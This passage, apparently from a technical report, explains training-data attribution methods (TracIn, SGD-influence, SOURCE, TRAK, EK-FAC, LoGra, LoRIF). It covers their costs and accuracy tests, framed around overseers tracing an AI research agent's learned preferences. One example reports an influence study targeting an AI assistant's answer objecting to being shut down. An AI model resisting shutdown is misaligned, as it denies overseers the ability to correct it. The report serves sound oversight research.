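At p = 0.5, a failed large run strengthens the preference for ablations as much as a successful ablation does, as the crashed run D did in the first worked example. At p = 0.9, a successful ablation adds only 0.01, a fifth of what it would have added at p = 0.5, because the agent was already likely to choose an ablation and that probability has little room to rise.

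A failed large run, by contrast, raises w more at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.5, but the agent attempts few large runs by then. Suppose that every ablation succeeds and every large run fails, and treat p as constant over each 100 episodes. At p = 0.5, 100 episodes add 2.5 to w from 50 successes and 2.5 from 50 failures. At p = 0.9, they add 0.9 from 90 successes and 0.9 from 10 failures. Early episodes therefore raise w more in total, and failures account for half of the rise at both values of p.

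Group-relative advantages further increase the failures' share of the rise. If a success is graded 1 and a failure 0, the average grade at p = 0.9 is 0.9, so a success has an advantage of +0.1 and a failure has −0.9. Each success then scores 0.001 and each failure 0.081, and the 10 failures account for 90% of the rise.

*A Snapshot of Influence* reports a similar pattern in reinforcement-learning agents much smaller than language models. When the target was the log-probability of a particular action, the most influential records early in training included those of that action with a positive advantage and those of other actions with a negative advantage. Towards the end of training, most scores settled near zero.

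However, TracIn scores do not always match the effect of removing an episode. In the first worked example, removing episode B raised p, but TracIn gives B a positive score because it treats the other episodes' advantages as fixed.

Methods also differ in how they treat near-copies. If an agent ran 50 almost identical ablations, removing any one would change little, although together they may have created the preference. TracIn gives each copy a share of the credit, which Garima and colleagues consider an advantage. But an overseer who wants to know what would happen without an episode needs the effect of removing it, and Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, consider TracIn's connection to that counterfactual unclear.

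### Following the training path

TracIn measures an item's effect at the time the model trained on it, but later training can reduce or increase that effect. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) compares the original training run with a hypothetical one that starts from the same weights and uses the same batches in the same order, but skips one item. The difference between the final weights of the two runs is the item's SGD-influence (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method).

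To estimate it without running the second run, suppose that item z was used alone, at step s only. Just after that step, the run without z differs from the real one by ηₛ∇L(z, θₛ), because it missed z's push. At each later step k, both runs train on the same data from slightly different weights. This multiplies the difference by (I − ηₖHₖ), where Hₖ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's data and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Therefore

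removal effect of z ≈ ηₛ ∇f(θ_T) · [Π (I − ηₖHₖ)] ∇L(z, θₛ)

where θ_T is the final set of weights and Π multiplies together the factors for all steps after s.

Because of these factors, an item's effect depends on when it appears in training. In a direction where the curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each later step keeps 90% of an earlier push, so about 35% remains after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. In a direction with no curvature, the whole push remains. The influence function misses these differences because it uses only the finished model, so it gives identical items the same score regardless of when they appeared.

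In the single-weight agent, later episodes can also increase the effect of an earlier one. Suppose an episode raised w from 0 to 0.05, while a copy of the agent skipped that episode and stayed at 0. If both then train on a successful ablation, the copy's w rises slightly more because it gave the ablation a lower probability, and the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04875. If both instead train on a failed large run, the copy's w rises slightly less, and the gap grows to 0.05125. A series of failed large runs can therefore magnify the effect of whatever started the preference.

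This comparison measures the replay effect, which is the effect of removing an episode while keeping all later training data as recorded. A real agent with a slightly different w might have chosen other experiments, and the formula does not account for that.

Exact calculation requires the weights from every step. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model anyone had applied it to by 2024 had 300,000 weights. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a less demanding method, which stores a compressed gradient for each item when training uses it. The method then works backwards from the last step to compute a "data value embedding" for every item, a list of numbers that summarises the item's push on the weights and how later training changed that push. The dot product of this embedding with a target's gradient gives the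 influence score, so evaluators can change the target without recomputing the embeddings.

The formula also shows that later items reduce an earlier item's influence when their gradients resemble its gradient. For example, an early text about quantum computing loses influence if many similar texts follow, because they would have taught the model the same thing. Similarly, removing the first crashed large run may have little effect if 50 similar crashes came after it.

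Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 1% of a large text collection and averaged the influence scores for each batch. Influence per unit of learning rate was very high in a brief opening phase, fell to a low level, and then rose gradually until the end. They attribute the opening peak to large early gradients, and the later rise to the fact that items seen late in training have less training after them to reduce their influence. A research agent's weights are already trained when its experiments begin, so its scores may not show the same opening peak.

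Applying the shortcut to an agent also calls for care, because it replaces the Hessian with products of gradients, which never give negative curvature. That suits text prediction, but in the single-weight agent an episode with a negative advantage has negative curvature, which is why failures enlarged the gap. Under the shortcut, failures would shrink the gap instead.

Bae and colleagues use a different shortcut, called SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps with learning rate η multiplies an item's average gradient by

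(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

When ηKσ is large, SOURCE's factor is close to 1/σ, the factor that the influence function uses. When ηKσ is small, it is close to ηK, the factor that TracIn would give if the gradients stayed constant. With η = 0.1 and K = 100, SOURCE and the influence function both give a factor of about 1.0 for a direction with curvature 1. For a direction with curvature 0.01, SOURCE gives 9.5 and the influence function gives 100. The influence function's factor is larger because it assumes that training converged in that direction, although the parameters had barely moved along it.

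Influence functions are roughly equivalent to SOURCE with a single segment. Using several segments lets evaluators separate stages of training, such as training on human text, human feedback and the agent's own experiments. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* points out that methods that differentiate through the whole training run do not need the model to have converged.

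### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) avoids the full Hessian by replacing the network with a simpler model. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights near their values at the end of training, so each item's gradient serves as its list of features. A random projection shrinks these gradients from millions of numbers to a manageable length while roughly preserving their dot products. The resulting model resembles logistic regression, for which statisticians already have a good estimate of leave-one-out effects.

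That estimate includes a denominator that corrects for the item's own effect on the fit, like the 0.9 in the average of ten outcomes. Park and colleagues found that it made little difference and dropped it. To reduce the effect of chance in any single training run, they then average the scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and set the smallest scores to zero. For a research agent, training several models could mean repeating an expensive run, but Park and colleagues also mention using several checkpoints of one model.

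### The linear datamodeling score

Since these methods rank items differently, evaluators need to compare their scores with real retraining. The same paper introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to do this. Evaluators draw random subsets of the training data and add up the influence scores of the items in each subset to predict how high f will be after training on it. They then train a model on each subset and measure f. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured values.

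For example, let four episodes P, Q, R and S have scores of +0.30, +0.10, −0.05 and +0.20, where a positive score means that the episode raised the agent's margin. Retraining on four subsets might give:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured margin | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 0.40 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Q, S | 0.30 | 2 | 0.7 | 3 |
| P, R | 0.25 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| R, S | 0.15 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |

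Two subsets differ by one rank each, so the sum of squared rank differences, S, is 2. The rank correlation for m subsets is 1 − 6S/(m(m² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means the predictions were no better than chance.

The LDS depends only on ranks, so doubling every influence score leaves it unchanged. A method can therefore have a high LDS and still be badly wrong about how far the preference would fall without a given group of episodes. The LDS also assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects, which is false if, for example, two episodes matter only in combination.

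Real tests need many more subsets. Park and colleagues used 100 random subsets, each containing half of the data, and trained five models on each to average out chance, for a total of 500 training runs. They then averaged the LDS over 2,000 test examples.

### What developers need to store

All the methods below need the training data. Developers can compute an influence function with only that data and the final model, but the other methods depend on records or models that they must plan for.

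| Method | What developers store | Can it separate early from late use? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Final weights | No |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and the learning rates | Yes, if it scores each episode at the checkpoint nearest its use |
| SGD-influence | Weights, batch contents and learning rate at every step | Yes |
| Data value embedding | A compressed gradient for each item at each use, and the final weights | Yes |
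| SOURCE | A few checkpoints (usually six in the original tests) and the learning rates | Between segments |
| TRAK | Several models, each trained on a random part of the data | No |

For a research agent, the stored data should include each episode's advantage and the training step that used it. Evaluators need the advantage to tell whether the episode pushed the agent towards an action or away from it. If the advantage isn't stored, they would have to reconstruct it from the grades of the whole group.

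Saving the weights after every update may be more practical for research agents than for models trained on text. The model that Si and colleagues trained has 30 billion weights, which take up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If each of their 68 rounds made one update, saving them all would take about 4 terabytes. A text-training run with 20,000 steps would need 1,200 terabytes for a model of the same size. Path-following methods also have to estimate the curvature at each step, so storage alone does not make them practical, but developers cannot recover discarded checkpoints without repeating the training.

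## Calculating influence in large language models

Two parts of the influence function become very expensive in a language model. One is the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The other is the gradient of every training item that might matter. Computing those gradients takes about as much work as one pass of training over the same data. For a language model's training text, the cost is often more than $1 million, according to Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*

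Evaluators save some of this work by first multiplying the target's gradient by the inverse Hessian, which gives a single list of numbers, v = H⁻¹∇f. Each item's score is then the dot product of v with the item's gradient, apart from the factor 1/n. This takes one product with H⁻¹ per target instead of one per item.

Researchers used to approximate v with iterative solvers such as LiSSA, which must start again for every new target and can need thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much compute as a gradient. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues approximated H with EK-FAC, which let them analyse models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest models previously analysed with influence functions had 300 million.

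### EK-FAC step by step

EK-FAC stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. Evaluators fit it once per model, and can then invert it cheaply for any number of targets.

1. **Replace the Hessian.** The Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, takes its place because it never has negative curvature and makes sense even if training stopped early. For a language model, G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is a gradient computed for next words that the model samples from its own predictions, not for the words in the training text.
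2. **Split G into layer blocks.** EK-FAC ignores interactions between weights in different layers, which leaves one smaller matrix per layer.
3. **Factor each block.** In a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the gradient from one token is the product of two short lists: the M activations a that enter the layer, and the P gradients δ at its outputs. If a and δ vary independently, the block equals A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of δδᵀ. The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Inverting the block then only requires inverting A and S.
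4. **Correct the eigenvalues.** The eigenvectors of A and S define a set of directions in the layer's weights. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each one directly, as the mean square of the sampled gradients in that direction.
5. **Add damping.** A constant λ goes on top of every curvature value before the inversion.

Most of the savings come from the third step. If M and P are both 1,000, the full block has a trillion entries, while A and S have a million each.

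The fourth step corrects some of the error from assuming independence. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, with a = 2 and δ = 1 in half of the samples and both zero in the other half. The corrected version measures the true curvature, the mean of a²δ², which is 2. The uncorrected version multiplies the separate means of a² and δ² to get 2 × 0.5 = 1, which would double the influence scores.

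Damping stops nearly flat directions from dominating the score. With curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.001, the inverse multiplies a gradient's three components by 0.1, 1 and 1,000. Grosse and colleagues set the damping term λ to a tenth of each layer's average curvature, which is about 0.37 here and changes the multipliers to 0.10, 0.73 and 2.7. This limits the error seen in the comparison with SOURCE, where the influence function overstated the effect in a flat direction. But λ has to be chosen, and if it is very large, the curvature stops mattering and the score becomes a plain dot product of two gradients.

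Even after the correction, EK-FAC leaves out interactions between layers and between the directions within a layer. It also takes memory to store three extra numbers per weight in a layer with as many inputs as outputs, and 5.25 per weight in a layer with four times as many of one as the other.

### Models of 810 million to 52 billion weights

Grosse and colleagues studied four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. They estimated how much 512-token passages from the models' pretraining text influenced the log-probability of a given answer to a prompt. Their calculations included only the weights in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a model's weights.

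Computing a gradient for every passage in the corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers tried two ways of searching less of it. In the first, they used a word-matching formula to pick the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the target, and computed influence scores only for those. This is quick, but it filters out passages that influence the model without sharing the target's words, which are often the most interesting ones. In the second, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages and scored each against many targets at once, so they had to compute each passage's gradient only once. To fit hundreds of target gradients in memory, they compressed each one, which had little effect on the scores.

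*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* checks its scores against the proximal Bregman response function rather than by retraining. This function is the change in a trained model when it fits one added item under a penalty for changing its weights or existing outputs. On small datasets and on an 810-million-weight model, EK-FAC matched this response about as well as LiSSA did and better than plain gradient dot products. This supports EK-FAC as a way of computing influence functions, but the paper leaves open how well the penalised response captures real training.

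The most influential passages changed with the size of the model. One target was an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the largest, the top passage came from a story in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. For a binary search with its variables renamed A, B, C and D, the smallest model's top passage just repeated those letters, while one of the largest model's top passages was a binary search in another programming language. As the models grew, English passages also had more influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the same targets.

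The researchers did some selection of these examples, usually setting aside passages whose influence came from only a few tokens because many of them looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such passages reflect an error in the method or real influence. For simple factual questions, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer. Still, *Under the Influence* found a similar pattern at a much smaller scale, where larger models brought up more of the grammatical structures related to reflexive pronouns. An overseer should therefore be wary of using a small model to trace a large research agent's preferences to save money, since the small model's results may link a preference for ablations to episodes that merely contain the word.

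A short list of the most influential passages also leaves out most of the influence on an answer. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the target. For the eight targets whose distributions the paper plots, no single passage would have raised the log-probability of the answer by as much as 1.

### Storing compressed gradients

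Query batching works if evaluators know all their questions in advance. If they think of a new one later, they have to compute every gradient again unless they saved the gradients. Saving them is difficult because one gradient of an 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

Most recent methods therefore store a shortened projection of each gradient, as TRAK does, but an ordinary projection matrix that reduces 8 billion numbers to about 4,000 would take up 128 terabytes. LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, uses the structure that EK-FAC also relies on. It shortens the activations a and the output gradients δ separately and then multiplies the two short lists together, so it never forms the full gradient, and its projection matrices take up about 1 gigabyte. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a dataset of a billion tokens, it processed data up to 6,500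 times as fast as EK-FAC.

Choe and colleagues also explain that discarding so much can work because damping already multiplies each direction's contribution by σ/(σ + λ), where σ is the direction's curvature. For the three curvatures in the example above, these factors are 0.96, 0.73 and 0.003, so dropping the third direction changes the result very little on average. But if a preference came from a handful of unusual episodes, their effect could lie mostly in a direction that the projection drops.

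Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied projection to a whole pretraining corpus in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Their method, TrackStar, scored all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) used to train an 8-billion-weight model, without filtering any out first. It reduced each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers. At two bytes per number, the projected gradients take up about 48 terabytes, compared with nearly 6 million terabytes for the full gradients.

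TrackStar also rescales every projected gradient to the same length, so that passages with unusually large gradients don't appear at the top for every question. For a research agent this would be a mistake, because it would keep only the sign of each episode's advantage. In the single-weight agent at p = 0.9, with group-relative advantages, a failed large run moved w 81 times as far as a successful ablation did. After rescaling, both would get the same score. Evaluators could avoid this by rescaling only the gradient of the log-probability and multiplying by the advantage afterwards.

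The largest model in these studies has 70 billion weights. *LoRIF* covers 3.8 million of its fine-tuning examples and claims the first demonstration at that scale in which evaluators can ask new questions without recomputing the gradients. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) still credits it with taking gradient-based attribution to that size. The run shortened long examples and did not include the pretraining corpus. LoRIF treats a layer's projected gradient as a grid of numbers and stores only a column and a row whose product approximates the grid. *Follow the Gradient* uses the same method to store 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

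How much accuracy these shortcuts cost is easiest to see on a small model that researchers can afford to retrain. *LoRIF* reports the following for GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, about 233,000 training examples and 487 targets:

| Method | LDS | Storage | Time to score all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, largest store | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
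| LoGra, largest store | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium store | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| LoRIF, smallest store | 0.14 | 4 GiB | 3 seconds |

Storing the gradients makes calculating influence hundreds of times faster or more, but heavy compression loses more than half of the predictive accuracy.

Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, get more accurate influence estimates from the same amount of storage. They use EK-FAC to choose a set of promising directions, keep the combinations of these along which the training gradients are largest, and store only the sign of each gradient along each combination, plus one scale per layer matrix. On GPT-2, 96 kilobytes per example gave a higher LDS than any rival compression method did with 1,536 kilobytes. A 32-billion-weight model needed about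 116 kilobytes per example, compared with 62 gigabytes for a full gradient. At that size they could only check that the rankings agreed with EK-FAC's, so they would not have noticed any error in EK-FAC itself.

Skipping the gradients for most items saves even more computation. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a compact text encoder to imitate a larger model's influence rankings, and processes examples 18 times as fast as the fastest comparable substitute. However, the rankings it imitates are themselves estimates, so its output adds a second layer of approximation. An encoder given only the text of an episode also lacks the advantage and the weights at the time, unless someone adds them to its input.

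### Influence across stages of training

The methods so far treat training as a single stage, but a research agent learns from human text before it runs any experiments. The second invented agent already had a margin of 0.4 at that point, and an overseer may want to know which texts contributed to its later preference. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, address this for a model that developers first pretrain and then fine-tune. Their score for a pretraining item z is

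∇f(θ₂) · (H₂ + αI)⁻¹ H₁⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₁)

where θ₁ and H₁ are the weights and Hessian after pretraining, and θ₂ and H₂ are those after fine-tuning. Reading from the right, the item's gradient and H₁⁻¹ give its effect on the pretrained weights. The factor with H₂ estimates, up to a constant, how much of that effect survives fine-tuning. The target's gradient then picks out the part that matters for f.

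The constant α represents an assumption that fine-tuning kept the weights close to their starting values. In the two pairs of models Bao and colleagues checked, the weights had moved by at most 8% of their original overall size. Neither pair involved an agent that had trained on its own experiments, so the developers of such an agent would have to measure how far its weights moved.

To test EK-FAC, Bao and colleagues trained a language model with only about 1.6 million weights and scored 500 training items for each of ten targets. They used conjugate gradient, a slow iterative solver, as the reference:

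| Method | Rank correlation with reference | Set-up time | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | (reference) | none | 914 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.52 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Gradient dot product | 0.22 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| TRAK | 0.01 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP weights only | 0.52 | 1.14 hours | 2.6 seconds |

By simple arithmetic, EK-FAC requires less computation than the reference once there are at least five targets. The correlations measure agreement with another influence calculation, not with retraining, so TRAK's 0.01 is weak evidence of how well it would predict the effect of removing data. The table also does not test the two-stage formula, because the small model had only one stage.

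The researchers asked a model with 560 million weights factual questions and checked whether the scores picked out sentences that stated the facts. The two-stage score beat the one-stage score and word matching when the damping was small. At the largest damping setting, it only slightly beat the one-stage score and plain gradient dot products. Even the best results were far from perfect.

The researchers also tried the method on a 3-billion-weight model, which had answered that fortune cookies originated in China. According to the top-ranked Wikipedia article, the cookies are not a tradition in China, and a similar one was made in Kyoto in the 19th century. The article is relevant, but the researchers had first narrowed the candidates to texts similar in meaning to the question, so a relevant article would have ranked first even if the influence scores were poor.

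### The size of an agent's log

For illustration, suppose that an agent with 100 billion weights has trained on 100,000 episodes of 50,000 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens in all. Computing a gradient takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to run the model and four to work backwards through it. One pass over the log therefore costs

6 × 10¹¹ weights × 5 × 10⁹ tokens = 3 × 10²¹ operations

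where the first factor is six operations for each of the 10¹¹ weights. On a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, this is about 2,100 GPU-hours. The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which is no longer negligible at 50,000 tokens, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.

Computing gradients for the agent's log is quite feasible. Grosse and colleagues scanned 10 million passages in 2023, also about 5 billion tokens, and by the same rule the pass through their largest model took about half as many operations as the agent's log would need. The corpus used for TrackStar was 32 times as large as the log. If the agent's developers had pretrained it on 10 trillion tokens, the log would be one two-thousandth of that. Rerunning the agent's experiments would probably take much more computation than the gradients, given the earlier estimate of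 up to 29,000 GPU-hours for about 8,700 episodes.

Storage depends on the compression:

| Stored for each episode | Size per episode | Size for 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, two bytes per weight | 200 GB | 20 petabytes |
| 2.4 MB, as in LoRIF's largest store for GPT-2 | 2.4 MB | 240 GB |
| 65,536 numbers, as in TrackStar | 131 KB | 13 GB |
| 8,192 numbers | 16 KB | 1.6 GB |

The store in the last row would fit on a phone, but it isn't the best choice. LoRIF's smallest store for GPT-2 used about 19 kilobytes per example and had the lowest LDS in the LoRIF paper's table, and GPT-2 is about 800 times smaller than this agent. Since the log has so few episodes, evaluators can store a megabyte or more for each. If they have only one target, they don't need to store anything, because they can take each dot product as soon as they compute the gradient.

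The log is harder to work with than a pretraining corpus in two respects, the first being that its episodes are longer. Grosse and colleagues used passages of 512 tokens, and the passages in TrackStar's corpus had at most 2,048. If the agent uses 200 of an episode's 50,000 tokens to choose between an ablation and a large run, the choice takes up 0.4% of the episode, and most of the episode's gradient may concern how to write code. Cutting each episode to its first 2,000 tokens would save computation and might keep the part where the agent makes the choice, but it would lose whatever the agent learned from writing and debugging the experiment.

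It is better to split an episode's score into parts for the proposal, the code and the analysis, which is possible because the episode's gradient is a sum over tokens. Grosse and colleagues warn that a token's share of the score does not measure the effect of removing it, because the token's gradient also depends on the rest of the text.

The approximations are also harder to justify for long episodes. The rank of a layer's gradient, a measure of its complexity, can't exceed the number of tokens that went into it. A 512-token passage therefore gives a fairly simple gradient in a wide layer, but 50,000 tokens can give a much more complex one, and a single row and column may capture less of it. EK-FAC also chooses its directions as if tokens were independent, which is unlikely to hold when an agent issues similar commands hundreds of times in one episode.

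The other difficulty is that each episode's gradient should be computed at the checkpoint where training used that episode, but TrackStar, LoGra and LoRIF compute all gradients at the final weights. If p rose from 0.5 to 0.9 while the single-weight agent trained, using the final weights would make an early successful ablation's effect on the weight look a fifth of its actual size, and an early failed large run's effect look nearly twice its actual size.

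Using the right checkpoints hardly changes the computation needed for the episode gradients, because each episode still needs only one, but it multiplies the other work and the storage. If there were 300 rounds with one update each, the saved weights would fill 60 terabytes, and a TracIn score would need the target's gradient at all 300 checkpoints. With 500 matched pairs, two orders, two proposals and 1,000 tokens each time, computing the target's gradients would mean processing 600 million tokens, or 12% on top of the log itself. Fitting EK-FAC at every checkpoint would add between 180 and 315 terabytes at two bytes per number, so sharing one fit across a segment of training, as SOURCE does, is more realistic.

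Developers can avoid most of this by storing the projections while the agent trains. The training program already computes the gradients at the right weights, though it normally adds them together across a batch. LoGra's small add-on layers can record each episode's projected gradient during the same calculation, and the data value embeddings of Wang and colleagues rely on gradients recorded in a similar way. The developers would have to use the same projection throughout training so that results from different rounds are comparable. A random projection is the simplest choice because it needs no curvature measurements. It takes more space for the same accuracy, but 100,000 episodes don't require much storage. If the developers leave the advantages out of the projections, evaluators can also recalculate the scores later under a different grading rule.

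## How well influence scores predict the effect of removing data

On models small enough to retrain, researchers can test influence scores by comparing predicted leave-one-out effects with measured ones. The predictions are good for simple models such as logistic regression. They are often poor for neural networks, and researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the scores and how much to the tests. Nearly all of these tests use fixed datasets, which are an easier case than data an agent collects itself.

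### What the formula assumes

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the training loss has a unique minimum, that training has reached it, and that removing an item changes the weights only slightly.

A neural network's loss has many low points, so different starting weights can lead to very different final weights with about the same loss, as Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) note in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. The loss can also curve downwards in some directions. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found a curvature of about −5 in an image classifier in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. Damping would have to exceed 5 to cancel it, but the regularisation in their experiments was around 0.0001.

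The derivation of influence scores assumes that the gradient of the training loss is zero, but developers tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or to keep the model from memorising its data. The scores also rely on a linear approximation around the current weights, so they are inaccurate if the true response to removing data is nonlinear, which is more likely when many items are removed at once.

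The influence formula doesn't require a single optimum. Schioppa and colleagues proved that if the Hessian at the final weights is invertible, slightly reducing an item's weight in the training loss creates a new solution close to the old one, and the formula gives the direction to it. But a model retrained from scratch is not guaranteed to reach that solution.

### Depth, width and weight decay

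Basu and colleagues began with a small network trained on Iris, a dataset of measurements of 150 flowers, because they could compute the network's exact Hessian. They removed one flower at a time, continued training from the finished weights, and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on the test flower that the network got most wrong.

The rank correlation was 0.97 after training with weight decay and 0.51 after training without it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, adds curvature in every direction, which brings the loss closer to the shape the formula assumes. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

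They then tested larger networks on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, each time for the 40 training images with the highest influence on the worst-predicted test image:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
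| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Influence scores generally become less accurate as the networks get deeper. Weight decay also reduced their accuracy for three of the five networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy also depended on the test image. For LeNet on MNIST, the correlation was 0.51 on the worst-predicted image and 0.29 on one with a typical loss.

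For the small convolutional network with weight decay, the predictions were accurate for the 100 training images with the highest scores and much worse for 100 images around the 30th percentile. This may be the most useful result for anyone who plans to read down a ranked list of episodes, because the ranking was much less informative about the effect of removal further down the list.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues also doubted the retraining results on this dataset. When they trained the original model for two more passes over the data, with nothing removed, its loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one image.

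### Whether the tests are at fault

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, ran the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They suspect that the earlier trend came from a lack of repetition and statistical testing. Unlike the original experiment, theirs retrained only the last layer and calculated influence only for its weights. On larger image datasets, the correlation was significant only for a small network and dropped sharply as the number of weights grew, which agrees with the results of Basu and colleagues.

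Epifano and colleagues argue, however, that low correlations on large networks may reflect how researchers run the test. As a shortcut, researchers continue training from the finished weights instead of retraining from scratch. On Iris, the test loss settled smoothly during this extra training. On MNIST it jumped, which suggests that the network left the low point of the loss where it had started. The measured effect of removing data would then include the effect of moving away from that point. Basu and colleagues had found that training from scratch gave similar correlations, but Epifano and colleagues doubt that this holds for large models and datasets.

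They also criticise rank correlation because it can make bad predictions look good, which is the opposite of the problem caused by the jumps. Two of their networks scored 0.85, but the predictions were close to the actual changes (up to a scale factor) in one and far from them in the other.

Epifano and colleagues conclude that such flawed tests give no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. That seems fair, but an overseer who wants to rely on the scores needs evidence that they are accurate, and these tests don't provide that either.

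### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offer another explanation. In their view, influence functions estimate a different quantity from the result of retraining, and estimate it well. They divide the gap between the score and the retraining result into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap arises because training from the original starting weights and training from the finished weights can lead to different solutions.
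2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty for moving away from the finished weights. Real retraining has no such penalty.
3. The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early, because retraining then also continues the unfinished training.
4. The linearisation error comes from treating a curved response as a straight line.
5. The solver error comes from approximating the product with the inverse Hessian.

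In the neural networks they tested, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps made up most of the difference. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a quantity that leaves those three out, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), against which Grosse and colleagues later checked their EK-FAC scores. It gives the weights θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ D(yᵢ, yᵢˢ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

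where θˢ are the finished model's weights, yᵢ and yᵢˢ are the new and the finished model's outputs on training item i, z is the item to remove, and λ is the damping. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far an output has moved:

D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ) · (y − yˢ)

The PBRF raises the finished model's loss on z while penalising changes in its weights and in its outputs on the training data. With the usual losses, the output penalty (the divergence term) amounts to training on the same items with the finished model's predictions as labels.

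The average of ten outcomes shows the difference from retraining. The outcomes average 0.6, but suppose that training stopped when the weight θ was still at 0.5. Someone now removes an outcome of 1.0 and trains to the end. The weight rises to 0.556, as if removing a high outcome had raised the prediction. In fact the extra training raised it by 0.1 and the missing outcome lowered it by 0.044. For this loss the divergence is ½(θ − 0.5)², so without damping the PBRF minimises

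½(θ − 0.5)² − (1/10) · ½(θ − 1)²

The solution is θ = 0.444, a fall of 0.056. The influence function, calculated at θ = 0.5, predicts a fall of 0.050, which is close to the PBRF. Retraining gives a change of the opposite sign, but that result is the misleading one here.

Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with all three alternatives on MNIST, removing 20 random training images one at a time. The rank correlations were:

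| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 images, chance alone could produce a correlation anywhere between about −0.45 and 0.45, so the scores showed no detectable relation to the results of retraining from the original start. The measured correlations are lower than many of those from Basu and colleagues, perhaps partly because random images tend to have smaller effects than the top-scoring ones.

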